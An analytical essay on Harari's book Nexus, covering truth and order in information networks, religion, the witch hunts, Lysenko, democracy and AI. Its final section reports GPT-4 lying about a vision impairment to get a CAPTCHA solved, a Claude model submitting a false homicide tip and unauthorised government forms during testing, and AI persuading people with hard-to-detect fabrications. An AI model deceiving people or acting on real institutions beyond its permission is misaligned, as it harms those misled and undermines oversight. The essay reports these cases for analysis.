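# Harari's Nexus: truth, order and AI in information networks

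## From Sapiens to Nexus: why Harari thinks networks need both truth and order

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari published his book *Nexus* in September 2024. He has a doctorate from Oxford, has lectured at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and became famous with *Sapiens*, a history of the human species. *Nexus* is about information networks, which consist of people, and now also computers, connected by the stories, documents and data they share. Harari thinks every such network must both discover truth and keep order, that these aims often conflict, and that artificial intelligence (AI) upsets whatever balance institutions have found between them.

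Harari uses "truth" to mean an accurate representation of some aspect of reality, and "order" to mean the stable cooperation of large numbers of people under shared rules. A society can have a great deal of order in this sense without being just or kind, as Nazi Germany did.

### From shared stories to information

Harari's interest in order is older than his interest in truth. At the start of *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump’s Core Delusion* (Klein and Harari, 2026), the journalist Ezra Klein remarks that Harari "really has one major topic: cooperation." In *Sapiens* Harari asked how humans came to rule the planet, and he repeats his answer in *Nexus*. Ants cooperate in huge numbers but rigidly. Chimpanzees are flexible but cooperate only with individuals they know, so a typical community has 20 to 60 members. Humans can't keep close bonds with more than a few hundred people either. But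 about seventy thousand years ago, he argues, changes in the brain and in language let *Homo sapiens* tell fictional stories and believe them. From then on strangers could work together so long as they knew the same story. The Bible links 1.4 billion Catholics in this way, and stories about currencies and corporations link some 8 billion people who trade.

Harari points to the appearance of trade between bands, artistic traditions, and the spread of humans across the globe, which is reasonable evidence that cooperation widened. The claim that stories caused this is more of a guess, because spoken stories leave no direct archaeological evidence, and Harari himself qualifies it with "apparently".

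Harari's favourite example is money. In *With “Nexus,” Yuval Noah Harari gives AI the big-history treatment*, he told the Audible editor Kat Johnson that dollars have no objective value and that their value comes from stories people believe. He calls money, laws and nations intersubjective, meaning that they exist because many people believe in them. *Select Quotes from Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus*, a blogger's collection of passages from the book, quotes him as saying that such things are powerful inside one network and "utterly meaningless outside it."

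Harari often calls these things fictions, which is a little misleading. A ten-dollar note buys ten dollars' worth of bread, and someone who knows that its value rests on shared belief can spend it as easily as someone who has never thought about it. An intersubjective reality therefore need not involve any false belief. Error arises when people mistake it for something else, for instance when they take a king's law for the will of a god. This distinction matters to the later question of how far order depends on error.

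In *Homo Deus* (2016) Harari moved from stories to information. He described animals, states and markets as networks that absorb data, make decisions and release data back, and he warned that better information technology might take power away from people. He also proposed testing whether something is real by asking whether it can suffer. A critic in New Politics objected that trees, rocks and quarks would all fail this test. In *Nexus* he uses a more ordinary notion of reality, in which a single universal reality includes both the stars and people's feelings about them.

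The new question in *Nexus* is why a species with so much information and power uses both so badly. Old fables blame character, as in Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", where a lazy boy enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. Harari thinks this diagnosis is wrong because power always comes from many people cooperating. He points out that most Germans in 1933 were not psychopaths, and argues that decent people will still make terrible decisions if their network gives them bad information.

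### The naive view and the populist view

According to Harari, the naive view of information stops people from seeing this. On this view, enough information leads to truth, and truth leads to both power and wisdom. People who hold it know that mistakes and lies occur, but they think the solution is more information. For example, one doctor with one patient may misjudge an epidemic, but thousands of doctors with data on millions of patients probably will not. They apply the same reasoning even to disagreements about values, and so see racists as people who lack facts about biology and history. It follows that deluded networks must be aberrations, which better-informed rivals will beat in the long run.

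Harari easily finds examples of optimism about information. Ronald Reagan predicted in June 1989 that the "David of the microchip" would bring down the "Goliath of totalitarian control". Google's mission is "to organize the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful". The Economist's review, excerpted in beSpacific's *The information wars are about to get worse, Yuval Noah Harari argues*, traces the idea to John Milton, who in 1644 wanted truth and falsehood to compete in print.

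These examples fit the chain unevenly. Reagan was talking about political control, and the Berlin Wall did fall a few months later, whether or not the microchip contributed. Google promises that information will be useful, and Harari adds the promise that users will become wise. The futurist Ray Kurzweil comes closer to it, with a "virtuous circle" in which information technology improves nearly everything. Harari admits that the naive view is subtler than his sketch of it. He is probably best read as attacking a habit of mind, common among politicians and technology companies, that few people would defend if they saw all the steps written down.

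Harari also rejects the populist view that information is only a weapon in struggles for power. He finds this view in Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro, and earlier in Marx and Michel Foucault. On this view, one should ask whose privileges a statement serves. Harari replies that if everyone who claims to speak the truth is really after power, so are populists. Some populists respond by telling people to trust only their own research, but no individual can collect the world's climate records. Others put their faith in scripture or in a leader they believe has a special bond with the people, so a movement that distrusted all elites ends up giving power to one man.

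### Information as connection

Harari himself starts from the observation that anything can be information. During the First World War, NILI, a Jewish spy ring in Palestine, signalled to British ships by opening and closing a window shutter. Ottoman soldiers could see the same shutter but learned nothing from it. Harari concludes that a thing is information when it connects points into a network. Information, he writes, "sometimes represents reality, and sometimes doesn't. But it always connects."

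Music is his clearest example, because a marching song keeps soldiers in step but is neither true nor false. Errors can also connect people, as astrology does. Roman emperors consulted astrologers before making decisions, and the astrology business was worth $12.8 billion in 2021. Truth can connect people too. Some 600 million people watched the moon landing in July 1969, and the accurate pictures gave them a feeling of human brotherhood. A video claiming that the landing never happened can connect its viewers just as well.

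If information is whatever connects, then "information always connects" is true by definition and cannot count as a discovery about history. Harari's more substantive claim is that truth is rare and loses in open competition. He told Johnson that a truthful account takes more time and money to produce than a fantasy, that reality is complicated while people like simple stories, and that the truth about oneself or one's nation often hurts. These reasons are plausible, but they are not a measurement, and he overstates the claim when he speaks. In the book he writes that most information does not represent anything, which covers songs and DNA. In the International Monetary Fund interview *Humankind's Comparative Advantage* (2024), he said that most information "is fiction, fantasy, and delusion." The second statement does not follow from the first, because a song can represent nothing without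 being any of those things.

### What mythology and bureaucracy cost

In Harari's account, large networks get their order from mythology and bureaucracy. Mythology is the shared stories that give a network its purpose and legitimacy. Bureaucracy is the documents, categories and officials through which people administer it.

Harari's example of mythology is the story of a carrier pigeon called Cher Ami. In October 1918, more than five hundred American soldiers were stuck behind German lines in northern France, and their own artillery was shelling them by mistake. Their commander, Major Charles Whittlesey, is supposed to have sent his position by Cher Ami, who flew forty kilometres in about forty-five minutes with a hole in his chest and a leg hanging by a tendon, and so saved the battalion. Harari tells this story near the start of his first chapter as an example of information, noting in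 passing that the details are disputed. Seventeen pages later he retracts most of it. The historian Frank Blazich went through the military records in 2021 and found that headquarters had learned the battalion's location about twenty minutes before the bird arrived. There is also no proof that the bird was Cher Ami, who may have been wounded weeks later in another battle.

The legend produced a modest amount of order. It gave the army's Pigeon Service good publicity, and it gave patriots and veterans a place of pilgrimage at the Smithsonian, where the stuffed pigeon went on display. But it also displaced the facts, even in the memories of men who had been there. Harari's larger example is the public image of Stalin, a character in a story whom millions obeyed. Stalin once told his son that neither of them was Stalin, and that Stalin was "what he is in the newspapers and the portraits".

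Harari uses the Bible as his example of bureaucracy. Its stories were essential to the Christian Church, but he argues that there would have been no Bible without church officials to curate, edit and distribute them. A story can connect millions of strangers only if it is the same everywhere, so somebody must choose the texts, settle the wording and send out copies. He adds that mythmakers and bureaucrats tend to have conflicting aims, and that Catholics and Protestants struck different balances between them.

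The loss of truth here is less obvious than with the pigeon. Officials who preserve a text also preserve its mistakes. Genesis traces all humans to one Middle Eastern family that lived about four thousand years ago, although the ancestors of Aboriginal Australians reached Australia more than fifty thousand years ago. Sorting things into categories also loses detail. A NILI agent who reported ten thousand Ottoman soldiers at Gaza might have been exactly right, but the British would still not have known whether they faced nine thousand veterans and a thousand recruits or the reverse. Harari uses that case to show that every representation leaves something out, and it applies especially to bureaucracy because files and forms consist largely of such counts. In a later passage in *Select Quotes from Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus*, he defends bureaucracy by arguing that it "sometimes sacrifices truth"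 but often does so for the sake of order.

Bureaucracy distorts information, but the pigeon story shows that it also preserves the evidence people need to catch distortions. Blazich could correct the myth a century later only because army clerks had kept records.

### Building a nuclear bomb

Harari's best illustration of truth and order working together is the atom bomb, which he discussed with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin in a Big Think interview (transcribed by The Singju Post as *We Can Split The Atom But Not Distinguish Truth*). Somebody who gets the physics wrong cannot build a bomb. But the physicists also need miners to dig the uranium, builders to put up the reactor, and farmers to feed everyone, millions of people in all. Telling these people that E = mc² will not motivate them to do the work. Harari says, "You always need to tell them some kind of fiction", and the people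 who supply the fiction give the orders. In Iran the nuclear physicists answer to experts in Shiite theology, as in the Soviet Union they answered to communist ideologues.

He put the contrast more sharply to Johnson, saying that a bomb will not explode if its builders ignore the facts of physics, but an ideology may well explode even if its makers ignore the facts. Errors in an ideology can go unpunished for years, whereas the bomb fails at once.

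"Always" is too strong. People also work for wages, out of fear, or because they believe, sometimes correctly, that an enemy is building the same weapon. Harari could answer that wages and enemies depend on money and nations, which are intersubjective. But then "fiction" would cover everything people agree on and would no longer imply that anyone is deceived.

More important, building the bomb takes both correct physics and mass cooperation, and there is no trade-off between them. More of one does not reduce the other or make up for a lack of it. A few specialists handle the physics, while everybody shares the story that helps them cooperate. The two concern different subjects, so a government can be right about neutrons and deluded about history. They conflict when belief in the story interferes with scientific work, as when the Nazi government drove Jewish physicists out of German universities.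 Several of those physicists went on to work on the American bomb.

### Is it a strict trade-off?

Readers can easily confuse three claims: that networks need both truth and order, that the two sometimes conflict, and that more of one always means less of the other.

Harari writes that to survive and flourish, every human network must "discover truth and create order" at the same time (p. 37, as quoted in *Select Quotes from Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus*). The example of the bomb supports this claim, at least for networks that take on something difficult.

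Harari also holds that truth and order sometimes conflict. He writes in the prologue that strong self-correcting mechanisms, the procedures institutions use to find and fix their own errors, "sometimes destabilise the network from within". He suggests that the Catholic Church may have lasted so long partly because its own mechanisms were weak.

There is much less support for the strict trade-off. Harari's moon landing example shows truth creating fellow feeling, and he says explicitly that scientific books and political speeches may connect people by describing reality accurately, though this takes a special effort. Some of his phrasing leans towards the strict version, such as the "always" in the bomb interview and the prologue's statement that large networks create order by relying on fictions and fantasies. Readers have picked this up. An online summary of the book, also called *Nexus*,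 states that "Too much truth can lead to social disintegration", which is not Harari's wording.

A defender of the strict version could argue that a badly run network may improve on both truth and order for a while, as a wasteful factory can make more of everything, and face the trade-off only once it has eliminated the waste. This position is coherent, but it needs a way to measure how much truth and order a network has and how near it is to the limit, and Harari doesn't offer one.

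The best objection to Harari is that accurate knowledge often strengthens order. A state that can count its people can tax them fairly and send grain where the harvest has failed, and a state that stops epidemics gives its citizens a reason to accept its rule. Barack Obama made a similar claim in Shanghai in 2009, when he said that the more freely information flows, "the stronger the society becomes." Harari quotes this line as an example of naivety.

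Harari concedes a good part of this, and he gives the strong example of child mortality. Goethe was one of seven children, and only he and one sister reached their seventh birthday. Four of his own five children died at or soon after birth, probably because their blood group was incompatible with their mother's. Half of such babies died in the 1790s, but with treatment under 2 per cent now do. Around 1797 about half of German children lived to fifteen. By 2020, 99.5 per cent did in Germany and 95.6 per cent did worldwide. Harari writes that these improvements could not have happened without collecting and sharing huge amounts of medical data, and that in this case the naive view "proved to be correct."

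Harari replies that the same modern societies that advanced medicine also heat the climate and build thermonuclear weapons, even though their leaders do not lack information about the dangers. This counts against the step from truth to wisdom, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about order. For that he needs his other argument, that Nazi and Stalinist delusions about race and class helped tens of millions of people act in unison, and that the Axis came close to winning the war in 1941 and 1942. The Axis did come close, but it lost, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Harari thinks the victory of the liberal democracies may prove temporary, and he could be right, but two defeated regimes are weak evidence that delusion is a durable basis for order.

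Whether truth conflicts with order seems to depend on what the truth is about. Knowledge of germs or neutrons mostly helps whoever is in charge. Harari's pessimism is more convincing when the knowledge undermines the story that leaders use to justify their power. He told Johnson that a politician who told the whole truth about the nation would be unlikely to win the next election. His discussion of the Church illustrates both kinds of truth. The Bible presents epidemics as divine punishment that prayer can lift, yet during COVID-19 the pope advised Catholics to isolate themselves instead of gathering to pray, and the Church carried on. It would have a much harder time announcing that the revelation it rests on was a mistake.

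## How churches, science and governments handled their errors before AI

Harari proposes self-correcting mechanisms, such as elections or peer review, as a remedy for networks that drift into delusion. His complaint about churches is roughly that they can find their errors and still refuse to admit them.

### Holy books and their interpreters

Harari argues that religion's most important job has been to give the social order superhuman legitimacy. If the rules come from an infallible god, no human may change them. But for tens of thousands of years gods spoke through shamans, priests and oracles, any of whom might lie or misremember. In the first millennium BCE, Judaism and similar movements tried to bypass these people with a new technology, the book. *Information has no essential link to truth*, a reader's detailed notes on *Nexus*, explains that with many copies in many places, believers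 could hold their leaders to the text, and nobody could easily tamper with it.

But somebody had to decide what went into the book. Harari compares two early Christian texts about women. The New Testament includes 1 Timothy, which calls for women's full submission and which some consider a forgery. It leaves out the Acts of Paul and Thecla, whose heroine performs miracles and baptises herself. Harari thinks such choices had far-reaching consequences, though he concedes that nobody knows exactly why they were made. It is hard to say how much this choice changed, because men already led most of the churches that made it. The canon may have reflected women's position as much as it caused it.

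The Bible also needed interpreters. It had no clear answers for a Jewish shipping magnate of the second century CE, so rabbis supplied them, first in the Mishnah and then in the Talmud, and later rabbis argued over how to read the Talmud. Faith in the book became, in Harari's words, "trust the humans who interpret the book" (*Select Quotes from Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus*). Among Christians, the Catholic Church likewise grew powerful as an interpreter, and the Protestants who tried to do without it ended up with interpreters of their own.

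Harari is a little hard on the interpreters. By his own account, the rabbis kept an old text usable in a changing world, which is a kind of correction. They could not easily admit that they were correcting it, because a new reading of an infallible verse has to be what the verse meant all along. Religions readily accept that individual believers make mistakes but exempt the institution, as in the Islamic saying that God will never let the community agree on an error. Harari prefers the US Constitution, which contains a procedure for amending itself.

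### Did print spread the witch hunts?

People who hold the naive view of information would replace the church with its opposite, a free market of information. Early modern Europe looks like a test of this idea. Printers produced more than 12 million volumes between 1454 and 1500, compared with about 11 million that scribes had copied in the previous thousand years. Copernicus's book on the heavenly spheres (1543) sold badly, while *The Hammer of Witches* (1486) was a bestseller. But Copernicus needed only a few astronomers who could follow the mathematics, and he found them. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* compares the flood of bad information to Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good, but the sales figures don't support that comparison.

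Belief in magic was much older than print, and for most of the Middle Ages the authorities were fairly tolerant of suspected witches. In the fifteenth century some theologians and inquisitors developed a theory that witches had made pacts with the devil and were conspiring against Christian society. Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, turned this theory into a handbook, the *Hammer*, with instructions for investigating, interrogating and convicting suspects.

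Harari writes that courts and mobs killed 40,000 to 50,000 innocent people as witches in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. His figure agrees with the usual estimate of about 45,000 executions, from some 90,000 prosecutions, between 1450 and 1750. He writes that the problem of the witch hunts was "created by information, and was made worse by more information." He says that it would be an exaggeration to claim that print caused the craze, but that it played a pivotal role in spreading belief in a conspiracy of witches.

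Sociologists have tested the role of print in witch trials with records from 553 towns and cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire. For each year from 1400 to 1650, they checked whether a city held its first witch trial and counted how many of the *Hammer*'s 28 editions, printed in nine cities, had come out in the previous ten years. They also allowed for nearby trials, trade links, religious battles, weather and the form of city government. About a quarter of the cities ever held a trial. When the number of recent editions rose from its average of 1.09 to 2.82, one standard deviation higher, the odds of a first trial rose by 29.7 per cent.

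The researchers call this association modest, and other influences look larger. Trials in neighbouring cities made a first trial more likely. A city one standard deviation above average in its links to other well-connected trading cities had nearly thirteen times an average city's odds of a first trial. Unusual weather made no difference, which counts against the theory that people blamed witches for failed harvests.

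The result for print is also less reliable than it looks. The count of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so it can only show that first trials were more common in the years after printers had been busy. Distance from the place of printing did differ between cities, but it had no effect. Anything else that rose and fell across the region along with publishing could have produced the same pattern. The researchers reply that books travel easily. They add that local demand for persecution probably did not drive the printing, since only five of the nine printing cities held trials and three of those held none after 1489. This is a fair answer about local demand, but it does not rule out demand across the wider region. Overall, the study gives some support to Harari's cautious version, in which print was one of several things that helped to spread the hunts.

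The witch hunts give less support to Harari's conclusion that an unregulated information market "may well prioritize outrage over truth." Kramer's *Hammer* carried a papal bull, an imperial decree and an endorsement from the theologians of Cologne, so it hardly came out of an unregulated market. It urged magistrates to accept torture and hearsay in ways that the law ordinarily forbade, and courts then did much of the killing. The hunts therefore look more like a failure of official safeguards than of free speech. Harari does discuss the bureaucracy of witch-hunting, and this reading suits his larger argument better, because the courts had procedures for catching false accusations and set them aside.

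### Why science did better

Harari credits the scientific revolution less to print or universities than to new institutions, such as the Royal Society of London (1660), the French Academy of Sciences (1666) and the early journals. These institutions sought trust by acknowledging that they expected to be wrong. Harari writes that "the discovery of ignorance" launched the revolution, and that even the most celebrated scientific works are sure to contain errors.

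Harari says scientists are as vain and stubborn as anyone else. Linus Pauling, one of the world's most famous chemists, attacked Dan Shechtman for reporting quasicrystals, solids whose atoms form an orderly pattern that never repeats. Georg Cantor's colleagues attacked him for his theory of infinite numbers. But science, unlike churches, rewards people who prove their elders' beliefs wrong, and Shechtman won a Nobel Prize in 2011.

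Harari defines science by its "curation institutions", which reward scepticism and innovation over conformity. *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a review in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that this misses what is special about science. A faculty of moral philosophers would fit the definition, the reviewer says, yet it makes no objective progress of the kind a biology department makes. Philosophers may dispute the example, but the logic is sound, because if two institutions both reward scepticism and only one of them progresses, scepticism is not enough to explain the progress. The reviewer suspects Harari of playing down free speech and trying to borrow the prestige of science for other kinds of expert.

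Harari's account partly explains how science corrects its errors. *Out of the loop* (Australian Book Review, 2024) summarises the process he describes as peer review and the replication of experiments, and moral philosophers have few experiments to replicate. Harari also remarks that a bomb will not explode if its builders get the physics wrong. He can therefore say that sceptical institutions are necessary, and that experiments and practical results show which ideas are wrong. But he spends far more time on the institutions. The review notes that when he discusses record-keeping in Mesopotamia, he is interested in bureaucracy and hardly at all in mathematics. A reader of *Nexus* could learn why scientists are willing to revise their views but not how they know which revisions to make.

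### Lysenko and Vavilov

Harari's contrasting case is Soviet biology under Stalin. In the 1920s Soviet genetics was well regarded abroad. Its leading figure, Nikolai Vavilov, travelled to about 50 countries to collect seeds for breeding better crops. Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a peasant family, promised much faster results. He chilled the seeds of winter crops so that farmers could sow them in spring, and claimed that this would greatly increase yields and that the plants would pass the change on to their offspring.

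*Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how several experts called the technique promising in 1929 but advised thorough testing first. The authorities ordered its immediate use in 1931. By 1935 it had proved too laborious to be practical and sometimes harmful, because it reduced germination. Lysenko blamed enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin. Of the 52 members of the agricultural academy, the state shot 12 between 1936 and 1938. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, after Lysenko had signed a complaint against him, and Vavilov starved to death in prison in 1943.

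After the war, some biologists still objected. They sent the party's Central Committee many complaints, and leaders of the Academy of Sciences protested against Lysenko's election to its governing body. Genetics stayed on the curriculum until August 1948, when Lysenko denounced it at a meeting of about 700 people, in a speech that Stalin had personally reviewed. At the time, Lysenko was promising Stalin 15,000 kilograms of wheat per hectare, when ordinary fields yielded 700 or 800. Genetics did not return to Soviet teaching and research until after Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in 1964.

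The usual lesson drawn from the Lysenko affair is that politicians should keep out of science. Times Higher Education's *Why dogma into science won't go* accepts this, but reports the historian Nils Roll-Hansen's view that there was more to the affair than a dictator backing a wrong theory. Borinskaya and colleagues write that Stalin's collectivisation of farming had brought hunger, so officials wanted quick results. Lysenko offered new varieties in two or three years, while geneticists asked for four or five. They add that Vavilov himself helped Lysenko in good faith when the agriculture minister asked him to.

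Soviet biologists found the error early and kept pointing it out for almost twenty years, but the state stopped them from repairing it. This matters for Harari's theory because the mechanism failed at repair, which science could do only while somebody with more power allowed it.

### The price of self-correction

Harari argues that self-correction, though useful, breeds disagreement, which is why not every institution adopts as much of it as science has. In his view, there are drawbacks to sacrificing either order or truth for the other.

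Scientists can tolerate the disagreement that self-correction brings because they don't have to keep order, as police and armies do. Two physicists can disagree for thirty years without disrupting public services, but a government would have more trouble functioning if every official questioned every order. This is a reasonable limit on what other institutions can learn from science. Harari doesn't say how much self-correction a government can withstand, though, and the Soviet example suggests that too little can also be harmful.

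### Democracies and dictatorships as networks

Harari defines a dictatorship as "a centralized information network, lacking strong self-correcting mechanisms", and a democracy as a distributed network that has them. In a democracy, companies, newspapers, cities, charities and families exchange information without going through a minister's office, and many make their own decisions. A totalitarian government wants all information to pass through the centre and wants to make every decision itself.

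Harari distinguishes democracy from majority rule. He holds that democracy guarantees everyone certain liberties that no majority can remove, including human rights such as the right to life and civil rights such as the right to vote. If 99 per cent of voters chose to kill the other 1 per cent, the result would be undemocratic even if the vote were honest. Limits on the majority are also practical, because a majority can be wrong, and if it closes the courts and newspapers it loses the means of finding out. Elections alone do not make a country democratic, since Russia under Vladimir Putin also holds them. Harari wants courts, the press and universities to look for errors independently of the government and of one another, because a government that supervises the search for truth can hide its own errors.

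Dennis Duncan, who has written a history of the book index, reviewed *Nexus* for the New York Times (reprinted by the blogger Tony in *New Book*). He finds the historical half of the book not "particularly expert", and the theory "too open to objection and counterexample" to be useful. Australian Book Review is kinder, calling the perspective fresh but simplified, with some cherry-picking. Duncan has a point about the definitions. If strong self-correction is part of what "democracy" means, then democracies correct their errors better by definition, and historical evidence can't confirm the claim.

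The definitions also combine two features, distribution and self-correction, that don't always occur together. The Holy Roman Empire was highly distributed, and witch-hunting spread through it without central coordination. Its free and imperial cities, which had wide powers of self-government, had nearly six times the odds of starting trials. Cities in the merchants' Hanseatic League, many of them also largely independent, had 82 per cent lower odds, so independence alone explains little about where trials started. Because the Empire lacked strong self-correction, it doesn't refute Harari's definition, but it does suggest that self-correction matters more than distribution.

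### Rome, radio and Chernobyl

Harari argues that no large ancient state could have been a democracy, because a democracy needs a conversation across the whole society. That conversation requires technology to carry it and people educated enough to follow it. Under the Roman emperors, elections survived locally, where people could still talk to each other. At Pompeii, for example, a painted election notice recommends a candidate because "He provides good bread".

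*Reason* objects that the Roman Republic fell partly because its communications were good. Julius Caesar spent nine years fighting in Gaul but stayed in the public mind by rushing his *Commentaries* home, where people probably recited them to large audiences. This made it easier for him to become dictator. Harari also leaves out the conventional causes, such as political brinkmanship and the failure of land reform.

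The reviewer admits that Harari sometimes claims only that Rome could not have supported a mass democracy across its empire. Caesar's dispatches do not refute that claim, because one general sending news to the capital is not a conversation among millions of provincials. Harari could even use the example, since he argues that good communications help both democrats and dictators. Arguably, a self-correcting mechanism failed in Rome. The early Republic appointed dictators, such as Camillus in 390 BCE, for a short fixed term to deal with an emergency, but Caesar had himself made dictator for life. Harari has no good reply about land reform, however, because a history that explains the end of the Republic by its information network leaves out too much if it does not mention who owned the land.

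Harari's account of the modern period is better supported. Around 1830, American newspapers had some 78,000 subscribers and perhaps 200,000 readers. Cheaper papers, the telegraph, radio and television then let a whole nation follow the same argument. Harari says mass media made large-scale democracy "possible, rather than inevitable." They let Nixon and Kennedy speak to millions of voters at once, but they also let Stalin address everyone from Kaliningrad to Vladivostok.

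Totalitarianism also needed administrators and a way for the centre to supervise them. The Qin empire in ancient China attempted something like total control and lasted only 15 years. The medieval Church wanted to direct people's daily habits, but it often clashed with kings, so no single authority controlled every part of believers' lives. Industrial economies could pay for far more officials, and the telegraph and radio connected them to the capital. In Harari's view, Stalinism showed that a network can become powerful with a great deal of order and only a little truth.

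His clearest comparison of the two systems is between nuclear accidents. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the news came out through the press, private organisations and the government, and engineers elsewhere could learn from it. Soviet officials knew about the Chernobyl accident in 1986 but suppressed the news, and admitted it only after Swedish scientists detected the radiation. Chernobyl was a far worse accident, so the comparison can't show that openness makes reactors safe.

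## What Harari says AI does to democracies and dictatorships, and the evidence

Harari calls AI an agent, meaning something that makes decisions and produces ideas itself, rather than a tool that people use. He thinks it differs from printing presses and radio stations, which spread whatever people gave them, because it can choose the message and even write it. Unlike a bomb, which doesn't pick its target, a program may now decide who gets a loan or which news a person sees.

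### Why Harari calls AI an agent

Until recently, every chain of information included people. A tax record on a clay tablet had no effect until an official read it. Computers can pass information to each other and act on it without a person in between. Harari imagines one program posting a false news story, another deleting it and warning others, and a third taking the commotion for a political crisis and selling shares. He also expects computers to become more powerful members of the network than humans. He sees no reason why people should keep their lead if power comes from understanding law and finance and inventing new versions of both.

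None of this requires a computer to feel anything. Harari separates intelligence, the ability to pursue goals, from consciousness, the ability to have experiences such as pain and love. In *Select Quotes from Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus* he says the book's main point "isn't about consciousness". This is sensible, since a program that refuses someone a mortgage has the same effect whether or not it is conscious.

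The phrase "alien intelligence" is harder to defend. Harari says AI becomes "more alien" as it evolves because it depends less on human designs. In *Review of Yuval Noah Harari's "Nexus"*, the technical writer Tom Johnson (2025) replies that language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to predict the next word from enormous amounts of human writing. He would call the models "aggregate human", and asks how artists can accuse AI of copying them if its output is alien.

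Johnson is right about where language models get their material. But Harari is mostly thinking about how a system reaches its decisions. His example is a move that the program AlphaGo made in 2016 against one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The move won the game, and AlphaGo's makers could not explain it. A system can learn from people and still decide in ways that no person would. "Agent" is a better word for this than "alien", which also suggests a visitor with plans of its own, and Harari has much less evidence for that.

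### Myanmar, a CAPTCHA and a false tip

In 2016 and 2017 Myanmar's army killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. Facebook was then a main source of news in the country. Its executives had set its algorithms to maximise engagement, roughly the time and attention users give to the site. Harari argues that the algorithms learned by trial and error that outrage is engaging, and promoted it though no one had ordered them to. He puts most of the blame on people such as the anti-Muslim monk Wirathu, the military chiefs, and the Rohingya militants whose attacks set off that round of violence. He also puts some of it on Facebook's staff. But even if the algorithms deserve just 1 per cent of the blame, he says, this was the first ethnic cleansing that was partly the fault of a nonhuman intelligence.

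The 1 per cent is an illustration, not an estimate. Measuring what the algorithms added would require comparing Myanmar with a similar country where Facebook showed posts in the order they arrived, and Harari has no such comparison. Army officers also produced plenty of the hatred themselves, through fake accounts and pages. "Decided" is a strong word for what the software did, which was to score posts by the attention they were likely to get, using a measure Facebook's executives had chosen. Still, nobody at Facebook picked the individual posts or asked for outrage, so the algorithms were agents in a limited sense. The company's attempts at correction were poor. At one point it relied on a single Burmese speaker, and when it tried to delete an ethnic slur, it also removed posts containing the word for "chair".

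Harari's other main example shows a clearer decision by an AI. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, testers from the Alignment Research Center, an independent group, gave the model the goal of getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. GPT-4 messaged a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to ask for help. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Harari stresses that nobody had told GPT-4 to lie or told it which lie would work.

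The testers did set up much of this. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, they had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It could not browse the web, so a researcher carried out all its commands. According to the same report, the early versions tested were ineffective at copying themselves or gathering resources on their own. Harari concedes that people supplied the goal, but his claim still holds because the model did come up with the lie.

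By 2026 such help was no longer necessary. On 18 July the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page, the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives, according to the Associated Press (2026, *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before sending them.

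This is better evidence for Harari than the CAPTCHA example. The model chose the task as well as the means, and acted on a real institution that had not agreed to take part. But nothing suggests that the model wanted to mislead the police, and Anthropic had sent it to random pages with an instruction to find something to do. The harm was small because an ordinary spam filter worked.

### Bots in the democratic conversation

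Harari thinks bots endanger the public conversation on which democracy depends, and he cites an estimate that they produced up to about 30 per cent of the content on Twitter. Older bots mostly repeated slogans, but new ones can argue, remember what a user told them last week and befriend people. Harari considers the friendships more dangerous than the arguments, because people change their minds more readily for friends than for strangers. In an interview for GZERO Media's *Yuval Noah Harari*, he said that simulated intimacy could "destroy trust between people" and with it their ability to hold a conversation.

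A review in *Reason* objects that Harari "stacks the deck" by portraying AI as superhumanly cunning and people as helpless. Harari uses the example of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory about a secret cabal. The reviewer responds that QAnon convinced some people who were already inclined to believe such things, which does not show that AI-made ideologies will convince nearly everyone. The reviewer argues that beliefs are harder to change than intellectuals like Harari suppose.

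Two experiments from 2026 test this, and they seem at first to contradict each other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

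To give the humans a good chance, the researchers recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Later they let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with a non-political chat (points out of 100) |
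| --- | --- |
| Random lay people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two studies) | 13.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to the various groups of humans. In the fourth study, AI and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

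So *Reason* is wrong if it means that arguments can't move people. But the AI's advantage came from its speed and length, not from befriending its targets, as Harari expects AI to do. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. These findings do support Harari's older argument that fantasy is easy to produce and truth takes more work.

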